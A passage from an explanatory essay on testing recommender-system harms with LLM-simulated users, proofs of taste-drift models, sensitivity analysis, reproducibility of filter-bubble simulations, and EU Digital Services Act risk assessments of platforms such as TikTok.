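where E stands for an average over simulated users. If human clicks change by 2.5 points for every simulated point, for example, a simulated rise of 0.4 becomes a predicted rise of 1.

Calibrated simulated responses give a valid estimate of a change's effect on people if the simulated response and the user's characteristics capture everything through which the change affects them, and if the calibration still holds in the new setting. On headline tests from the website Upworthy, uncalibrated simulated responses recovered only 39% of the effect measured in people, and a flexible calibration recovered the rest.

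Both conditions can fail for a new feature. AlignUSER receives pages as text, so if the text doesn't mention autoplay, the model gets the same input whether or not the next video starts automatically. It will then predict that autoplay has no effect, and calibration cannot correct this. Persson and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot in general verify an estimate for a new intervention without data on human outcomes.

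Random assignment offers less protection against confounding in a simulation than in an experiment on people. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found that changing the intervention can also change the hidden characteristics of the simulated user. If the page includes a bedtime reminder, for instance, the language model might simulate someone who already worries about sleep. Comparing the page with and without the reminder would then mix the reminder's effect with the difference between the users. Researchers can check for this by asking the simulated users about something the reminder could not have changed, such as where they grew up. Specifying relevant characteristics in advance reduces the problem.

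Simulated users have therefore matched some single choices and some population totals, but they have not been shown to reliably predict the effects of unfamiliar changes. That ability matters most for unanticipated harm, which often begins with a change for which no records exist. Before Facebook gave thirty points to a comment, it had no data on how people would post under that rule. A simulator could match every earlier record and still be wrong about the new rule, just as the fixed-attention model fitted the bored viewer perfectly until the service changed its videos.

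One common check, described by Balog and Zhai, tests a simulator on pairs of systems where researchers already expect one to do better. This check is weak because a simulator can pass it many times without predicting a result that would surprise its designers. A harder test would have the simulator predict the results of past changes that surprised a company. Those results would have to be absent from the language model's training data, and the predictions would have to be made before anyone revealed the outcomes. The recommender studies described here do not report such a test. The test would also have to cover a long enough period, since a simulator calibrated on a two-week experiment has no human data on what happens after six months.

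## What proofs and simulations each establish

Proofs and simulations can both cover longer periods than most experiments, but they support different kinds of claim.

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, over any length of time. The two-urn result, for example, holds however many customers join the line, but it does not cover a shop whose customers have different tastes.

One example is enough to show that something can happen, and so to refute a claim that it never does. The two-video feed is a counterexample to the claim that every resting point of Lankireddy's bandit is stable. A simulated run can also serve as the example if the claim concerns a limited period, so it can show that a taste reaches 0.99 but not that it stays there forever.

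Repeated simulation runs estimate how often an outcome occurs, but only for the mix of users the researcher chose. An outcome that never appears may still be possible. If 1,000 independent runs produce no harm, the researcher can be 95% confident that the rate of harm in the simulation is below about 0.3%. On a platform with 100 million similar users, that rate could still mean harm to up to 300,000 people.

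Whether a harm shown in a proof or simulation occurs on a real platform depends on people there behaving as the researcher assumed, and only measurement can establish whether they do.

### A taste that drifts

An invented example shows the difference. A user's taste for some topic is a number *x* between 0 and 1, and it starts at 0.1. Each time the feed shows the topic, the taste moves a fraction *a* of the remaining distance to 1:

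*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *a* (1 − *x*(*t*))

Every step multiplies the distance from 1 by 1 − *a*, so after *t* steps

*x*(*t*) = 1 − 0.9 (1 − *a*)^*t*

For any fraction *a* above 0, the last term shrinks towards zero and the taste tends to 1. This proof is complete and requires no data about people.

The proof does not establish how fast the taste grows. That depends on *a*, which someone would have to measure. After 100 steps, the taste is about 0.67 if *a* is 0.01 and about 0.19 if *a* is 0.001. It passes 0.9 after 219 steps in the first case and 2,197 in the second. If the feed shows the topic once a day, 219 steps is about seven months and 2,197 steps is about six years.

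A simulation of many users has the same gap. Suppose harm begins at a taste of 0.5. If half of the simulated users have *a* = 0.01 and the rest have *a* = 0.001, half will pass 0.5 within 100 steps. If only one user in ten has the higher value, a tenth will. Simulating a million users would estimate either figure to within about 0.1 percentage points, but would not show which mix matches real users.

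Now add an equal pull back to the starting taste:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *a* (1 − *x*(*t*)) + *a* (0.1 − *x*(*t*))

The taste settles where the two pulls cancel, at *x* = 0.55. The original theorem is still true, but it does not apply to this user. If the pull back were much weaker, the theorem would still not apply, but its practical conclusion would hold. For example, if the pull back is a hundredth as strong as the pull towards 1, the taste settles at 0.99.

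| *a* | Taste after 100 steps, no pull back | Taste after 100 steps, equal pull back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.001 | 0.186 | 0.182 |
| 0.003 | 0.334 | 0.303 |
| 0.01 | 0.671 | 0.490 |
| 0.03 | 0.957 | 0.549 |
| Any (long-run limit) | 1 | 0.55 |

### A feed that responds to the user

So far the feed has shown the topic at every step. Simulation becomes more useful when researchers relax such assumptions and no simple formula gives the answer. Suppose the feed shows the topic with probability *x*, so people who like it more see it more. When it shows something else, the taste moves the same fraction *a* of the way towards 0.

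If a researcher simulates 10,000 of these users for long enough, about 1,000 will end up with a taste close to 1 and about 9,000 with a taste close to 0, even though all of them started at 0.1 and followed the same rule.

The result has a short proof. From a taste of *x*, the expected rise is *x* · *a*(1 − *x*) and the expected fall is (1 − *x*) · *ax*. These are equal, so the average taste stays at 0.1 forever. Such a process is a martingale, and by a standard theorem, a martingale confined between 0 and 1 eventually settles. This one can settle only at 0 or 1, because at any value in between, each step would still move it by a noticeable amount. Since the average stays at 0.1, 10% of users must end at 1 and the rest at 0.

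The proof can also be used to check the program. With 10,000 users, chance should move the figure by only about 0.6 percentage points either way. A result of 15% would mean the code contains an error or follows a different rule.

A shorter simulation would not show the split. With *a* = 0.01, most users would still be within about 0.03 of where they started after 100 steps. The average of *x*(1 − *x*), which reaches zero when everyone has settled, takes about 6,900 steps to halve. An analyst who tracked only the average taste would never see a change, even after every user had become either devoted or indifferent.

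### Studying several possible worlds

Recorded behaviour usually fits more than one account of what people want. *Multiversal Simulacra* (Ekstrand, 2021) therefore describes simulation as a way to study several possible worlds. Researchers simulate each one in the hope that the actual world is among them and that later evidence will narrow the set. They can also simulate worlds that ours might become, for example if an education programme reduced a bias in how people choose.

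Ekstrand arranges the methods by how much control they give the researcher. Recorded data allow the least. Researchers gain more control by resampling such data, for instance to give men and women equal weight, or by generating artificial data from a model that imitates a real dataset. A full simulation, in which simulated users respond to recommendations over many rounds of retraining, allows the most control. The more control a method allows, the weaker its connection to what people actually did.

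Simulations have a clear advantage over real data because the researcher knows what each user truly prefers. Ordinary tests score a recommender on records that are incomplete and biased towards popular items. In a simulation, researchers can compare that score with one based on every user's true preferences, and so measure how misleading the test is.

The actual world may not be among the simulated ones. If every simulated world has users with fixed tastes, more evidence will only identify the fixed-taste world that fits best.

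### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers change their assumptions, rerun the simulation and see how much the result changes. Ekstrand argues that getting the assumptions exactly right matters less if a conclusion holds across the plausible range. A conclusion that modest changes overturn is highly tentative. He recommends plotting the result against the assumption as a "response curve", so that someone who later measures the real value can read off the outcome. The two columns of the drift table are response curves.

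The table also shows that testing only one outcome can mislead. The long-run limit does not depend on *a* but changes greatly when there is a pull back, while the taste after 100 steps depends mostly on *a*.

The other mistake is to change one assumption at a time. At *a* = 0.001, adding the pull back lowers the taste after 100 steps by only 0.004, so a researcher who tested only that value might conclude that it hardly matters. At *a* = 0.01, it lowers the taste by 0.18. Researchers need to vary such assumptions together, but ten assumptions with five values each give almost 10 million combinations, so in practice they run a sample.

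### Experiments without shared standards

A sensitivity analysis usually changes a model's parameter values. A more demanding test is whether the result holds in a model with different rules for users or the recommender. Researchers can compare models only if they measure the same thing in each, and they often don't.

In *Simulation as Experiment*, Amy Winecoff and three colleagues at Princeton argue that most recommender simulations are experiments, because the researcher changes one condition, holds the others fixed and measures an outcome. But the field lacks the agreed definitions and methods that experimenters in other disciplines rely on.

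Their main example is four simulations of filter bubbles. Chaney's study and one by Mansoury and colleagues attribute the harm to algorithmic feedback loops. The studies by Jiang and Aridor locate the cause in users' own preferences and behaviour. The different user models might explain the disagreement, but the studies also measured different things:

- Chaney measured how much the items consumed by pairs of users overlap.
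- Aridor mainly measured the distance between the items one person consumes in succession.
- Jiang used another measure of change within a single user.
- Mansoury measured how far each user's preferences had moved from their starting point, and how far men's preferences differed from women's.

The two studies differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference produced the disagreement. Aridor's study also measured overlap between users, much as Chaney's did, and on that measure recommendations made users more alike in both studies. The simulated users in the two studies choose in very different ways, so this agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

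Winecoff's team also tried to reproduce two published simulations, which took months of trial and error even though both reports were detailed. The choice of how to pair users, which changed the conclusion of Chaney's experiment, was one line of code among hundreds. The team recommends that most studies report a few core measures, and that researchers use standard implementations and publish their code.

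*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) meets several of these recommendations, including published code and established measures, but shows that they are not enough. The study tested eight personalized algorithms on four datasets over about 50 rounds of retraining. Almost every algorithm concentrated recommendations on fewer items over time. Two methods that rerank the list to favour less popular items had lasting benefits, though these were sometimes modest on sparse data.

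The study varies the recommender and the dataset but simulates only one kind of user. Each user picks one of 30 recommended items at random and rates it, and the program draws the rating from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Fewer than one rating in 2,000 would be below 3, so these users almost never dislike anything. If the recommender keeps showing them popular items, they keep choosing those items and rating them highly. In Horta Ribeiro's simulation, replacing random choice with choice by utility largely removed the drift towards extreme content, so the same change might affect the results here.

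The accuracy results have a related weakness. On one dataset, 8,485 users start with about 300,000 ratings and each add one per round, so about 59% of the ratings are simulated after 50 rounds. Holzleitner and colleagues split the growing dataset at random into training and test data, so by that point the test mostly measures how well an algorithm predicts random picks from its own lists. They acknowledge that they leave out individual differences in behaviour and that the effects may be stronger or weaker in practice.

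### Fitting a simulation to field data

How realistic a simulation must be depends on its purpose. Winecoff's team contrasts two examples. Thomas Schelling's housing model is very unlike a real city, but it shows that a simple preference about one's neighbours is enough to produce segregation. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working scale model of San Francisco Bay to test a proposed dam. Its engineers calibrated the model by adjusting it to match measurements from the bay. The model indicated that the dam would not improve the water supply and would do severe ecological damage.

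Schelling needed only to show a possible mechanism, while the engineers needed a forecast. A recommender's effects are harder to forecast than water flows. Water obeys the same physics after someone builds a dam, but people may choose differently once the recommender changes, as Cen's strategic film viewer does.

Calibration can also fail when there is too little data. Suppose a platform measures the drifting taste after 100 steps and finds 0.186. A model without a pull back fits this measurement exactly if *a* is 0.001, and a model with an equal pull back does so if *a* is about 0.00106. But after 1,000 steps, the first model predicts a taste of 0.67 and the second predicts 0.50. To tell them apart, the platform could keep measuring, or stop showing the topic and see whether the taste falls back.

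The best data for calibration come from randomized experiments on real users. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), which gives an industry view, calls these the gold standard for measuring the effect of a new system. It also notes that they are costly, that a company can run only a few at once, and that their results may not hold when conditions change. A sound approach is to calibrate a simulation on some experiments and test its predictions on others. Matching ordinary behaviour is a weaker test, since Li and Ji's language models matched it but still mispredicted the effects of interventions.

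### Can a simulation produce any result?

A simulation with enough adjustable parts can arguably show whatever its author wants. The drifting taste example lends this some support, because three reasonable-sounding rules give very different results. Under one, everyone becomes devoted to the topic. Under another, everyone settles about halfway, and under the third, nine in ten people lose interest. A researcher who tried a dozen rules and published only the most alarming result would mislead readers without stating anything false.

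Researchers can choose their assumptions but not what follows from them. For example, when the feed shows the topic with probability *x*, 10% of users end up devoted to it for any value of *a* between 0 and 1. Critics can dispute the rule, and if the code is public, they can also change the rule and rerun the program.

The objection also matters less for some claims than for others. One plausible model is enough to show that a recommender can polarize its users while predicting their clicks correctly, even if other models produce less polarization. A forecast needs more support, because other plausible models may give different results. The best support is a successful prediction of measurements that were not used to build the simulation. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation has some support of this kind, because the later experiment at a retailer found the concentration they had predicted.

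### What European law requires platforms to assess

In the European Union, the largest platforms have a legal duty to look for such harms. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires them to assess "systemic risks" from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms. They must do this at least once a year and before releasing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Platforms must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

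In the assessment, platforms must consider the severity and probability of each harm, but the law does not prescribe a method for estimating either. Under a recital, which guides how courts read the law, platforms should also use the best available scientific insights and "test their assumptions with the groups most impacted", as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 90*. For recommenders, this would include testing the user model on the people it might fit worst.

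Test accounts and the platform's own logs can supply evidence about existing features. For a feature that nobody has used yet, the platform has to rely on a simulation or a small trial.

Published assessments reveal little about which of these methods platforms use. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 report. In that report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure to similar videos may harm well-being even when each video is within the rules. But it rates this risk only as part of a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and dangerous challenges. TikTok rates the category's severity before safeguards as "Medium-High", its probability as "Likely", and the risk that remains after safeguards as "Medium". The report contains little about how TikTok examined what people see after a first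 video, or whether the content becomes more extreme.

The evidence for the safeguards is also weak. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that break up runs of similar videos, but the report does not state how much repetition they allow. To support its "Medium" rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, the models deal with videos that TikTok permits, so removals cannot show whether the models work. A count of how often people get five similar videos in a row, with and without the models, would be more relevant.

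TikTok may have done analysis that it did not publish. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) reports that the Commission had access to internal data and documents for its investigation of the app's addictive design. In February 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

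In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026) extended the criticism to how the feed recommends more of whatever a person has interacted with. The Commission reasoned that TikTok treats repeated viewing of weight-loss videos as interest in them and gives viewing time more weight than a tap on "not interested", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* (2026). The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what people say they want, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* (2026). The findings are not a final decision.

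Assessments are also becoming harder to compare, a problem the simulation studies share. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) argued that consistent and reliable metrics would considerably strengthen the process. But Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that Meta, TikTok and several other companies had changed how they score risks, which makes it hard to tell whether a lower rating means a safer service.

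Independent auditors review the platforms' compliance each year, but many declined to judge areas that regulators were investigating, saying that the regulators had information the auditors could not see. For this reason, KPMG did not assess TikTok's measures to protect minors. Deloitte left out seven areas at the shopping platform Shein, including part of how the company explains its recommender and lets customers change it.
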